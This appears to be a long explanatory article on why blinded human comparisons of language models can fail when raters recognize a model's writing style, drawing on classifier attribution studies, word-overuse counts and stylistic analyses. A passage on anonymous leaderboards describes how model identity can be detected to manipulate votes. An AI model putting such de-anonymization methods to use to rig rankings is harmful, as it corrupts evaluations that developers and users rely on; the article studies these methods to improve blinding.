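# How blind comparisons fail when raters recognize the output of preference-trained language models

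## Blind comparison of models before and after preference training

In a blind comparison of language models, people judge answers without knowing which model wrote them. Developers use these comparisons to find out whether a round of training has improved a model, and researchers use them to choose between models. Blinding is familiar from drug trials, where doctors and patients who know who received the drug may see the improvement they hope for. With language models, the researcher usually hides the model's name but leaves the answer unchanged. This may not be enough, because answers from one model often share a recognizable style, and a rater who recognizes it can tell which model wrote them.

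In these comparisons, raters judge a model against an earlier version of itself. Models are usually trained in stages. The first and largest stage produces a base model, which is trained only to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. A base model may answer a question, but it may also continue with five more questions, because documents that contain one exam question tend to contain others. Instruction tuning is a smaller round of training on requests paired with suitable responses, after which the model reliably responds to a prompt instead of continuing it.

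Preference training normally comes next and uses judgments about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate model to predict those judgments, then train the language model to produce answers that the predictor scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the predictor and trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers. An output's training stage is the point in this sequence that its model had reached, and the reference model is the earlier version in a comparison. The reference is often the instruction-tuned version. If it is the base model instead, the comparison mixes the effects of instruction tuning and preference training.

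In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees a prompt with one answer from each version, in random order, and picks the better one. The win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins. If the preference-trained version wins 124 out of 200, its win rate is 62%. When there are several models, and some pairs have met more often than others, researchers commonly convert the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model:

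log [ P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) ] = s(A) − s(B)

Here s(A) and s(B) are the strength scores of the two models, and the left-hand side is the log-odds that A wins. The win rate depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. Equal scores give a win rate of 50%, and a win rate of 62% corresponds to a difference of about 0.49.

The formula has no term for what the rater believed about the source, so anything that sways the choice affects the scores. Suppose the preference-trained version's answers would earn a difference of 0.20 on their merits, which is a win rate of 55%, and raters who recognize this version favor it enough to add 0.29. The fitted difference is then 0.49, and nothing in the 200 choices distinguishes this case from one in which the answers were that much better.

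### Hiding the name and hiding the style

Blinding is meant to keep a rater's existing opinion of the source out of the rating. In *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) define it chiefly as not knowing whether a person or a machine wrote the answer, and argue that it leaves evaluators to judge only content and quality. In a before-and-after comparison, the relevant opinion is about the two versions of the model, and it can bias the rating toward either one. One rater may assume that the later version is better, while another may be tired of polished chatbot prose and mark it down when they recognize it.

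Label blinding hides the names of the models but leaves the text unchanged. Style blinding also alters or matches the texts so that their style no longer reveals the source. Most researchers who describe their studies as blinded do not specify which kind they mean, but Dinç, Akay and Ates (2026) did in *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*. They put 40 questions about a childhood bleeding disorder to GPT-5.3-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, removed the model names from the 120 answers, and had three clinicians score each answer on seven qualities. They called their procedure "model-name blinding rather than complete style blinding" because the writing styles of language models can be recognizable.

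Their coding scheme also let reviewers tell the sources apart without knowing anything about each model's habits. Each model kept the same letter through all 40 questions, so B was always Gemini. By the tenth question, a reviewer could have formed a view of B and read its eleventh answer in light of that view.

The scores are roughly what one would expect if that had happened. On completeness, all 80 answers from the other two models received exactly 4 out of 5, while Gemini's averaged 4.95. On six of the seven qualities, the three reviewers agreed on the score for every answer. But this is weak evidence, because a coarse scale on which nearly everything earns a 4 or a 5 could produce much the same pattern. Gemini's answers may also actually have been more complete, since they were longer (473 words on average, against 284 for GPT and 328 for Claude) and easier to read.

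### From training to rating

The same ambiguity arises when a preference-trained model beats its reference model. Training can raise the rating along three paths:

- Training improves the content. The answer is more accurate or covers more of the question, and the rater prefers it for that reason.
- Training changes the style, and the rater likes the new style.
- Training changes the style, the rater works out from the style which model wrote the answer, and then judges it by what they expect of that model.

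Blinding fails only when a rater's recognition of the model affects the rating. A rater who simply likes short paragraphs and a friendly opening would give the same rating with no idea where the text came from. People disagree about whether such preferences should count in the model's favour, but that disagreement is about what the comparison should measure.

Better content is hard to separate from better-liked style, such as greater length. In *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, Ozcan and Allaf (2026) had three orthodontists score chatbot answers to 60 patient scenarios. Among the English answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest. Its answers averaged 547 words, about twice the length of those from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o. Total score correlated with word count at r = 0.75. After Ozcan and Allaf adjusted for length, Gemini's lead became a slight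 deficit. The raters may have liked long answers, but a longer answer can also address more of the patient's concerns, so the adjustment may remove some real quality along with the padding. The adjustment also cannot show whether any rater recognized Gemini.

Raters can also recognize an answer's source from its content. The evidence comes from *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026), which compared each model's answers to questions about a German oral-cancer guideline with and without access to the guideline text. The study did not concern preference training, but because it held each underlying model fixed, its design is closer to a before-and-after comparison than the usual contest between chatbots from different companies is.

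In an earlier round of scoring, the system with guideline access had cited its sources in 89.3% of answers, far more often than the others. This made its answers easy to recognize, so the researchers deleted the citations from all the answers and had three experts score them again. They also asked the experts to guess, for each answer, whether the model had used the guideline. The experts were right in 98.5% of 1,498 guesses, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

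Vollmer and colleagues concluded that they had not achieved blinding. They attributed this partly to surface cues that survived the deletion. They also hypothesized that the experts recognized the answers written with the guideline because those answers were better grounded and more complete. If this is right, style blinding could not have hidden the source from these raters without changing the content. Raters may likewise recognize a preference-trained model by the quality of its answers wherever it is clearly better than its reference model.

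### Distinguishable, recognized and biased

People who worry that a blind has failed often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that the texts are statistically distinguishable, that raters actually recognize them, and that recognition changes the ratings.

A researcher can find out whether the texts themselves can be told apart by training a classifier on outputs from both versions of the model and testing it on held-out outputs. But even a near-perfect classifier may rely on small differences in the frequency of ordinary words, which a clinician reading one answer after another might not notice.

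The natural way to test whether raters recognize a model's output is to have them guess which model wrote it. Jiang, Sun and Chen (2026) did this in *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information*. After the scores were locked, their two raters reread 20 of the anonymized answers and named one of five candidate models for each. They got 11 of 40 guesses right, or 27.5%, against a chance rate of 20%. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 14.6% to 43.9%, so the data are consistent with both random guessing and accuracy at twice the chance rate.

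Ozcan and Allaf ran a similar check with three models, so chance was about a third. Their raters scored 42%, 38% and 47%, which they took to mean that the blind had held. That may be right, but all three raters scored above chance, and samples of 30 answers each are too small to settle the matter. A blinding index would properly measure how far such guesses depart from what a successful blind would produce.

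Recognizing a model's output biases a rating only if the rater's expectations influence it. Vollmer and colleagues' results hint that this influence may have been small in their study. Their experts could tell the two kinds of answer apart almost every time, and rated the answers written with the guideline 0.61 points higher for accuracy on a five-point scale. A language model judging the answers without the condition labels put the gain at 0.64. If expectation had inflated the experts' ratings by much, their figure would probably have been clearly larger than the model's. The comparison is imperfect because the model read the same recognizable texts, and Vollmer and colleagues warn that its agreement with the experts does not establish independence from their bias.

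A study can show directly that belief about the source changes ratings if it holds the text fixed and varies only what raters believe. Comparing blinded with unblinded ratings is not sufficient if the texts also differ, as they did in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, which compares blinded and unblinded physician assessments of answers to complex medical dilemmas. The unblinded ratings were of answers that physicians had generated with the models, and the blinded ratings were of answers that a third party had generated. The sources cited in the unblinded set had a median impact factor of 4.6, against 3.6 in the blinded set. A difference in ratings between the two sets could therefore come from the answers, from knowledge of the source, or from both.

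The win rate is biased only if raters recognize the source and their expectations about it affect their ratings. If they guess the source but are right only half the time, their expectations favour each version about equally often, so the effect adds noise but largely cancels out of the win rate. Showing that two models write differently is therefore only weak evidence that a particular comparison was biased.

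### How often studies report or test the blind

The best available count of reporting practice comes from the review by Tam and colleagues, published in September 2024. They searched PubMed for papers from January 2018 to 22 February 2024 and found 142 healthcare studies in which people evaluated the output of language models. Of these, 41 (29%) reported blinding, 20 (14%) were unblinded and 80 (56%) did not say. (The counts add up to 141, which leaves one study unexplained.)

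The figures are more than two years old and cover only medicine. They also depend on what the studies reported, so some of the 80 that did not mention blinding may still have blinded their raters. The count of 41 may overstate how many studies had effective blinding, because a study could qualify by mentioning blinding without checking whether its raters could identify the source. Only 29 of the 142 studies compared language models with one another, so the review is of limited relevance to blind comparisons between two models.

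Some more recent papers acknowledge the problem of style but don't test for it. Isleyen and Aydemir (2026), in *Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality*, compared three chatbots on 36 pharmacology questions for oral surgeons, with the two authors serving as the raters. They randomized the order of the 108 answers, concealed the models, and relied on an instruction not to try to identify them. Such an instruction may discourage deliberate guessing, but it cannot stop raters from recognizing a style they already know. They list "partial deblinding through stylistic recognition" as a limitation, and give bullet points versus prose as an example of what might reveal a model, but their methods include no test of whether it did. Dinç and colleagues likewise mention length, formatting and recurrent phrasing as possible clues but describe no attempt to have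 the reviewers guess.

Other studies do not raise the issue, even where their design makes it pressing. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) reports 29,140 blinded ratings from 47 people, who each scored ten models' answers to 62 questions. Before the model names were removed and the rating began, each rater had entered all 62 questions into all ten models through the models' own web pages and saved the answers. The raters also reported using such systems at least 20 times a week. They could have recognized a model by its style or remembered an answer they had collected.

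Two of the ten models, Claude and Gemini, ended up far ahead of the other eight. The study's design makes it impossible to tell whether recognition contributed to that gap, and Aledhari and colleagues do not mention recognition among the limitations in their main text.

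## How classifiers identify the model or training stage behind a text

A rater can recognize a model from its answers only if those answers differ from the other model's. A classifier, a program trained to identify the source of a text, can check for a difference before anyone recruits raters. If both sets of answers came from the same distribution, the classifier would be right about half the time on answers it has not seen. Accuracy reliably above half means the answers contain some trace of their source.

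The test also works with more than two models, and *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies it to several groups of them. Most of the paper's results are for models from different companies. It has much less evidence on versions of one model at different training stages, and that evidence needs more careful reading.

### The method

Every model should get the same prompts, because a classifier will use any difference that helps it tell their texts apart. If one model had answered questions about cooking and the other had answered questions about tax, the classifier could score close to 100% by sorting the texts by topic. Sun and colleagues collected 11,000 texts from each model and labeled them by source. They trained the classifier on 10,000 texts from each model and tested it on the remaining 1,000 from each.

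The classifier combines LLM2vec, an existing text-embedding model, with an added layer that gives each candidate model a score. A text-embedding model is a network that converts a passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar wording or meaning get similar lists. The researchers trained the combined network until the true source usually scored highest. The classifier read only the first 512 tokens of each text (a token is a word or part of a word).

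An older and cheaper method counts words. Each word, or pair of neighboring words, gets a weight known as TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency). In its basic form, the weight of a word w in a text is:

(number of times w occurs in the text) × log (number of texts / number of texts that contain w)

A word that appears in every text gets a weight of zero, since log 1 = 0. A word that is frequent in one text and rare in the others gets a large weight. Logistic regression then learns how strongly each word points to each model. With two candidates, A and B, it has this form:

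log [ P(A wrote it) / P(B wrote it) ] = b + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …

Here the x's are the TF-IDF weights of the words in the text, the c's are the classifier's learned coefficients, and b is a constant. A positive coefficient means the word is evidence for A. On answers from five chat models, with punctuation and formatting removed, this method was right 85.5% of the time, compared with 95.1% for a fine-tuned embedding model. But researchers can read its coefficients to see which words most affected its classifications.

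A classifier's accuracy has to be compared with chance, which depends on the number of candidates. Classifiers reached 59.8% accuracy in two of Sun and colleagues' experiments. One involved four sizes of the same model, so chance was 25%, while the other involved two models, so chance was 50%. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1, the four-way result is 0.46 and the two-way result is 0.20.

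Low accuracy is also harder to interpret than high accuracy, because it may only mean that the classifier was weak. Sun and colleagues tried five embedding models on the same outputs from four base models. Accuracy was 66.0% with BERT, from 2018, and 87.3% with LLM2vec, from 2024. BERT evidently missed information in the texts, and LLM2vec may have missed some too. So a classifier's accuracy on held-out texts is, apart from sampling error, a lower bound on how distinguishable those texts are.

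### Accuracy between models

Sun and colleagues' main results are as follows.

| Candidates | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Five chat models | 20% | 97.1% |
| Four instruct models | 25% | 96.3% |
| Four base models | 25% | 87.3% |
| Four sizes of Qwen2.5 instruct | 25% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base and instruct | 50% | 96.8% |
| Llama and Gemma, tuned on the same dialogues | 50% | 59.8% |
| One model at five sampling temperatures | 20% | 37.9% |

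The chat models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all now old. The instruct models were small open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with seven to nine billion parameters. The base models were the same four models before any training to follow instructions.

Later training and a difference in tasks could both contribute to the gap between 87.3% for base models and 96.3% for instruct models. For Llama and Qwen, the gap was wider, at 81.7% as base models and 97.8% as instruct models. The base models continued passages from web pages, while the instruct models answered requests. A half-finished news article may leave less room for a model's own style than an open question does.

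The classifiers also worked on kinds of prompts they had not been trained on. Sun and colleagues trained one classifier on each of four prompt collections, two of synthetic prompts and dialogues and two of real conversations with chatbots, and tested each on all four. The lowest of the 16 accuracies was 88.3%, for a classifier trained on synthetic prompts and tested on real conversations. The classifier trained on those same conversations reached 91.8% on them, only 3.5 percentage points higher.

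How accurately a classifier identifies the model behind a text depends on the kind of task. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) had eight models from eight families answer 799 open-ended prompts. A logistic regression classifier using layout, grammar, vocabulary and embedding features identified the source model 81.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. They then trained the classifier on three of their four prompt sets and tested it on the remaining one, which contained five kinds of task. Accuracy was 95.3% for advice and argument, 87.8% for creative writing and 84.7% for explanation. It fell to 39.4% when the models had to combine supplied sources and 35.9% when they had to rewrite a supplied text.

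These last two tasks fix much of the content in advance, so less of the text depends on the model. Raters are therefore more likely to stay blind when they compare rewrites of the same paragraph than when they compare pieces of advice. Many of the medical chatbot studies, such as Ozcan and Allaf's, ask for advice or explanation.

Sampling settings, which determine how a model picks each next token, affected the text much less than the choice of model did. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, while other methods draw at random from the likely ones, and a higher temperature makes the draw more random. Sun and colleagues generated answers from a single Llama model under four such methods and trained classifiers to tell the methods apart in pairs. Accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 59.6%, with chance at 50%. Accuracy in telling five temperatures apart was 37.9%, which they call marginally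 better than chance, though it is nearly double the 20% expected from guessing. Even so, when developers compare two versions of a model at slightly different temperatures, the temperature difference probably reveals little about which version wrote a text.

### Base and instruct versions of the same model

For a before-and-after comparison, the relevant test is whether a classifier can separate two versions of the same model. Sun and colleagues report one such result: 96.8% accuracy in separating the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. They mention it in a single sentence as an example and don't specify, in the main text or the appendix, which prompts the two versions received.

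This omission matters because the classifier could have reached a high score from subject and genre alone if the two Qwen versions got separate prompts, as the base and instruct models did elsewhere in the paper. There, the base models got passages from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and the instruct models got requests from UltraChat, a collection of synthetic dialogues. One FineWeb passage is the opening of a press release about sepsis, and the base models continue writing about sepsis. When an UltraChat request asks how to build a referral network for a business, the instruct models reply with numbered tips.

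The sampling settings may also have differed. In the rest of the paper, base models ran at temperature 0.6 with a repetition penalty, and instruct models used greedy decoding. Judging by the sampling tests, the temperature difference would have inflated the figure only slightly, but those tests did not include a repetition penalty.

Accuracy might well stay high with matched prompts, because a base model does not always answer the question and a classifier could easily detect that. But the classifier, like any rater, would then mostly be detecting whether the text was an answer. The instruct version has also been through every later stage of its training, so even a result without this problem would combine the effects of instruction tuning and any preference training that followed.

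### What tuning does to a signature

Another experiment by Sun and colleagues shows more directly how later training changes a model's signature. They fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on UltraChat, a set of dialogues written by ChatGPT. Before fine-tuning, a classifier could tell the two models apart 96.5% of the time, slightly below the 98.3% reported for the same pair in the main results. Afterwards, it could do so only 59.8% of the time. Learning to answer from the same examples had made the models hard to distinguish, despite their different designs and original training.

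Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, one on answers written by Llama's instruct model and the other on answers written by Gemma's. A classifier told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time.

So the examples used in tuning can largely determine how recognizable a model is. The same could be true of preference training. DPO often uses chosen and rejected answers that other models wrote, and the trained model might pick up their style. In RLHF, the model learns from scores on its own answers, which might keep it closer to its earlier style or exaggerate whatever the raters liked. These are guesses, because Sun and colleagues tested only supervised tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers.

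Modarres and colleagues looked at what happens when the amount of tuning varies. They used LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights alone and learns a small update to add to them. This let them apply the update at any strength:

W(α) = W₀ + α ΔW

W₀ stands for the original weights, ΔW for the learned update, and α for the update's strength, which takes eight values from 0 (the starting model) to 1 (the fully tuned one). The starting models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and the tuning used mathematics problems.

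As the strength α rose, the classifier got better at telling the tuned model from the starting model. Neighboring strengths were much harder to tell apart, and for Llama the classifier stayed close to chance on most of these pairs. Qwen's outputs changed more, and unevenly. A series of small updates may therefore leave each version nearly indistinguishable from the one before it, even when the last is easy to tell from the first. Developers who release frequent updates may be able to keep a comparison blind against last month's version but not against last year's.

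Training on mathematics problems rewards correct solutions, while preference training rewards whatever raters favor, which can include tone and layout. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Modarres and colleagues compare a supervised checkpoint (a copy of the model saved after supervised training) with the DPO or RLHF checkpoint made from it, and neither measures how detectable a model is before and after RLHF. Given their results, a classifier's accuracy at identifying the preference step could be anywhere from barely above chance for a light update to nearly perfect for a heavy one.

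A developer who has kept the checkpoints from before and after preference training can directly measure how well a classifier tells their outputs apart. Both checkpoints would answer the same few thousand prompts under the same sampling settings. The developer would then train the classifier on both answers to some of the prompts, test it on both answers to the rest, and compare its accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing.

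### Anonymous leaderboards

Public leaderboards provide evidence from a setting much closer to a blind comparison. On LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the site combines the votes into a ranking. Anyone who can identify a model could vote to raise or lower its rank, so researchers have studied whether the answers stay anonymous.

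Some methods of identifying a model require choosing the prompt. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) separates these active methods from passive ones, which work on whatever the model wrote. It cites LLMmap, an active method that identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from eight specially designed exchanges. Voters on LM Arena can use active methods because they write their own prompts, but raters in a typical blinded study can't, since the researcher chooses the questions.

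Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. The cruder one was to ask the model "Who are you?" The answer revealed the model's family or developer more than 90% of the time for every model they report, but Chatbot Arena already discarded votes on answers that mentioned a model's name.

For ordinary prompts, the researchers gathered 50 answers to each prompt from each of 22 models. They trained a separate classifier for every combination of prompt and target model. Each classifier's data consisted of 50 answers from the target and 50 from the other models, with a fifth held out for testing. Classifiers that used a bag of words, a count of how often each word occurs, were right between 92.0% and 95.8% of the time on English prompts for the seven models listed, where chance is 50%. Those that used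 only the number of words in the answer were right 67% to 78% of the time.

These figures come from unusually favorable conditions, because each classifier had already seen dozens of the target's answers to the same question it was tested on. It could learn, for example, that one model nearly always recommends the same book, which would be useless for any other question. A rater who sees each question only once doesn't have this advantage. Some raters in Aledhari and colleagues' study had a little of it, since they had collected one answer from every model to every question before they rated anything.

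Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, set a harder test that is closer to a rater's task. Their detector gets two answers to an unseen prompt, one from a target model and one from another model, and has to pick the target's. They used 12 models, with 1,000 prompts for training and 200 for testing, and ran the test separately on real conversations from LM Arena and on Alpaca, a collection of synthetic instructions.

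InterPol itself is a small language model that learns to give each answer a score f for its resemblance to the target. The training objective treats the chance of picking the target's answer as

P(pick the target's answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−[f(target's answer) − f(other answer)])

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with resemblance to the target in place of quality.

To make the detector's training harder, Cho and Kim also produced imitations of the target model's answers. They trained a second small model to imitate the target, then blended its new weights with its original ones. When the new weights made up 50% of the blend, the model's answers somewhat resembled the target's, and at 75% the resemblance was closer. They trained the detector first on the imitations that were easier to distinguish from the target's answers, then on the harder ones.

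The table gives the share of correct choices, averaged over the 11 other models. The neural classifier is a fine-tuned network broadly similar in design to the one Sun and colleagues used.

| Target and prompts | Word count | Bag of words | Neural classifier | InterPol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Arena | 55.6% | 70.9% | 89.8% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4o, Alpaca | 49.3% | 63.1% | 72.6% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Arena | 79.2% | 88.7% | 90.8% | 100.0% |
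| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Alpaca | 61.8% | 79.8% | 82.8% | 94.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Arena | 63.9% | 85.1% | 88.3% | 94.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Alpaca | 52.5% | 76.7% | 82.5% | 98.2% |

Counting words was much less accurate here than in Huang and colleagues' study, at 63% to 89% instead of 92% to 96%. The models were different, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the drop probably comes from the new prompts. Length barely helped the detector on Alpaca, except with Gemini. InterPol's accuracy still stayed near 90% or above throughout, so the answers contained a good deal of information that simple counts did not capture.

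Cho and Kim give two reasons to doubt that their detector, InterPol, succeeds by noticing which answer is better rather than by learning style. When they hid the prompt, its accuracy on the Arena prompts was 87.9% for GPT-4o, 98.9% for Gemini and 98.1% for Claude, so it was not relying on how well an answer fit its question. When they replaced the competitors with models that had similar ratings on LM Arena, it still reached 94.9% for GPT-4o and 98.9% for Claude, although it dropped to 80.6% for Gemini. Quality could still have contributed, since some aspects of it, such as how detailed an answer is, are visible without the prompt.

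Related models were harder to separate. Claude Sonnet 4 and the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet are the closest this study has to a before-and-after pair. On Arena prompts, the bag-of-words classifier distinguished them 63.5% of the time and InterPol 91.5%. For GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, the figures were 69.0% and 74.0%, while a general-purpose language model given only a few labeled examples reached 87.0%. Results for related models vary too much from pair to pair to predict accuracy on a new pair without testing it.

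### Models released in 2026

Newer models are not generally harder to recognize. The eight-way test by Modarres and colleagues included two models from 2026, Gemma 4 31B and a version of DeepSeek-V4 Flash. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) used a larger set of 34 models, released between September 2024 and October 2026, to generate stories, news articles and opinion pieces.

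Researchers in one study asked five leading language models which model had written each text, instead of training a classifier. The models had no list of candidates, example texts or web access. Three of the five almost always identified the company correctly when it was OpenAI, Anthropic or Google: Claude Fable 5.2 in 99.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 97.8% and Gemini 4 Argon in 97.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol was right in 58.8%. On texts from the other eight companies, even Fable 5.2 was right only 35.1% of the time.

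Telling apart two versions of a model requires identifying the exact model, since both versions usually come from the same company. Results were far weaker for exact models than for companies. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of texts from the three oldest models in the set, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same company.

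This offers little reassurance to anyone running a before-and-after comparison. Desai and colleagues found that success depended on how long a model had been public, which suggests that the language models had not seen enough text from the newest ones. A detector has a far easier task when it has labeled examples from both versions and only has to choose between the two.

Signatures can also survive a change of version. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces ATLAS, a method that learns how each family of models tends to write, then assigns a new text to the family most likely to have produced it. When both the subject area and the model version differed from those in training, ATLAS was right 74.27% of the time, nine percentage points better than the best competing method. Traits that stay the same across versions help trace a text to its family, but they cannot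 help a rater tell the versions apart.

In other cases a new version reads quite differently from the last. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of texts by Kimi K2.6 to the Chinese company Moonshot. But it and the two other strong detectors attributed at least 89% of texts by the next release, Kimi K3, to Claude. The detectors might have defaulted to a familiar name, but they also cited habits of Claude's that they had rarely found in earlier Kimi models. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with Anthropic's reports that Moonshot had used Claude's outputs for training. If that training explains the resemblance, Kimi K3 would be a commercial example of the effect Sun and colleagues produced deliberately by tuning one model on another's answers.

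### From classifier accuracy to a rater's blind

Classifier accuracy measures how much information about the source is available in the text, not how much of it a rater notices. Sun and colleagues' classifier was trained on 10,000 labeled texts per model, while most raters have never seen labeled answers from either version. With only 10 training samples, the classifier's accuracy on the four instruct models was 40.3%, against a chance rate of 25%.

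A classifier can also use cues that help a person little. With the words of each answer shuffled, it still identified which of the five chat models had written the answer 88.9% of the time, though it reached 73.1% accuracy from formatting alone, which anyone can see.

Raters in a pairwise comparison have an advantage over most classifiers because they see two answers to the same prompt, while most classifiers judge one text at a time. Modarres and colleagues tested how much this kind of context helps by subtracting the average embedding of all the candidates' answers to a prompt from the embedding of each answer. The result represents how each answer differs from the others. For Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, this raised the embedding classifier's accuracy from 59.7% to 73.3%, and for two sizes of Gemma 2 from 72.7% to 88.5%. A rater who reads two answers side by side can make a rough version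 of the same comparison.

Raters may also know that several answers came from the same model, as in Dinç and colleagues' study, where each model kept the same letter throughout. Suppose a rater guessing which of two models wrote a single answer is right 60% of the time. If 25 answers carry the same letter and the rater's errors are independent, the majority of the 25 guesses will be right about 85% of the time. Researchers can remove this advantage by reassigning the letters at random for each question.

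A classifier is therefore most useful as a check before a study begins. If a strong classifier trained on thousands of answers cannot separate the two versions, raters are unlikely to tell them apart by style, although an expert might still recognize one by its factual accuracy, which a classifier may not detect. If the classifier separates them easily, raters may or may not be able to do the same. Vollmer and colleagues' experts almost always recognized the answers written with the guideline, while Jiang and colleagues' raters did not reliably beat chance. The researchers could have learned whether their raters were blind only by having them guess.

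## Phrasing, hedging and formatting that give preference-trained models away

Most signatures are features that human writers and base models also produce, such as bullet points, polite openings and the word "nuanced", but at different rates. A feature is stronger evidence of the source when the ratio between the two models' rates is larger, and it helps a rater more often when it appears in more answers. A word that one model uses eighty times as often as the other is strong evidence, but it gives away few answers if it appears in only one out of sixty. Bold headings may be weaker evidence each time, but a rater may see them in many answers.

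### Formatting, words and letters

Sun and colleagues tested which features of their models' answers identified the source. To isolate formatting, they kept only the markdown (the symbols that produce headings, bold and italic type, lists and code blocks) and replaced everything else with "xxx". To isolate wording, they deleted punctuation, markdown and extra spaces. They then shuffled the words and, in a further test, the letters.

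| What the classifier saw | Chat models (chance 20%) | Instruct models (chance 25%) | Base models (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Markdown only | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Words only | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| Words only, shuffled | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Letters only, shuffled | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |

Shuffling the words destroys the grammar and the argument, yet it lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only five to seven points. So word choice alone contains a great deal of information about which model wrote a text. Some of the differences are in words that nobody would think of as a habit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other chat models. Shuffling the letters leaves little except the letter counts, which hardly differ between models. Sun and colleagues describe the resulting accuracy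 as approaching chance, though for the chat models it is nearly double chance.

A classifier also needs very little text. For chat and instruct models, the first token of an answer was enough for about 50% accuracy.

The table's largest contrast is in the markdown row, where accuracy is 77.7% for instruct models and 38.5% for base models. This suggests that training after the base stage gives each developer's model its own way of laying out an answer, while base models mostly write plain text. But the base models were continuing news articles, which rarely need bullet points, while the instruct models had a different task. Base models also differed from one another in their use of punctuation and other special characters. Deleting these characters lowered the base-model classifier's accuracy by 11.9 points and the instruct-model classifier's by only 2.5.

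These tests also compare models at the same stage of training, so they show how one developer's models differ from another's. If every instruct model put the same three bold headings in every answer, markdown would not help this classifier tell them apart, but readers could still easily use it to tell an instruct model from a base model. The tests also cannot separate the effects of the preference step from those of instruction tuning.

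### Openings and vocabulary

Much of the information in the first token comes from stock openings. GPT-4o often began with "Certainly" or "Below is", while Claude tended to begin with "According to the text" or "Based on the text" when the prompt included a passage. Gemma's instruct model often used "let me" and "know if", probably in offers of further help. The base models most often began with "the", "and", "of", "to" and "in", with a lot of overlap between models. Part of this contrast comes from the difference in task, since a text that starts with "of" continues an existing sentence.

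The most careful count of overused words is in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025). Juzek and Ward took 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use. They gave the first half of each to the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, with the same instruction to continue the article. Each version produced more than two million words. The last column of this table shows how many 300-word answers a rater would have to read, on average, to see the word once at the instruct model's rate.

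| Word | Base, per million words | Instruct, per million words | Answers per sighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 65 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 27 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 28 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 | 32 |
| necessitate | 0.6 | 9.6 | 347 |

The ratios are very large, though imprecise where the base model used a word only once or twice. But a rater watching for any single word on this list would have, at best, about an even chance of seeing it in a session of 20 answers. Raters can recognize an individual answer by its vocabulary only by combining evidence from many such words.

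Juzek and Ward also compared the instruct model's text with the real second halves of the abstracts. The instruct model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of them significantly more than the human authors did. Some of these words reflect subject matter rather than style. "Radar," for example, rose by about 2,600% because several abstracts were about radar and only the instruct model stayed on the subject.

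### Grammar

The grammar of chat models also has a recognizable bias. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares several families of open models with human writers across genres such as conversation, fiction, academic prose and news. Except for Qwen's models when writing fiction, all the models used more present participle clauses ("The council approved the plan, giving residents a new park") and more nominalizations ("the implementation of the plan" where a person might write "they carried out the plan"). The models also used longer words on every dataset. These findings agree with earlier work by Reinhart and colleagues (2025).

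Comparing a model's writing with human writing can't show when the model acquired the habit. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) includes base models and combines counts of many grammatical features into six scales. The base version of Llama 3.1 was closest to human English overall. OpenAI's old base model davinci-002 also did well, which the paper attributes partly to its having had no instruction tuning or RLHF and partly to its training data containing no text from earlier language models. Llama's result is some evidence for the first explanation, since Llama is much newer and its training data probably did include such text.

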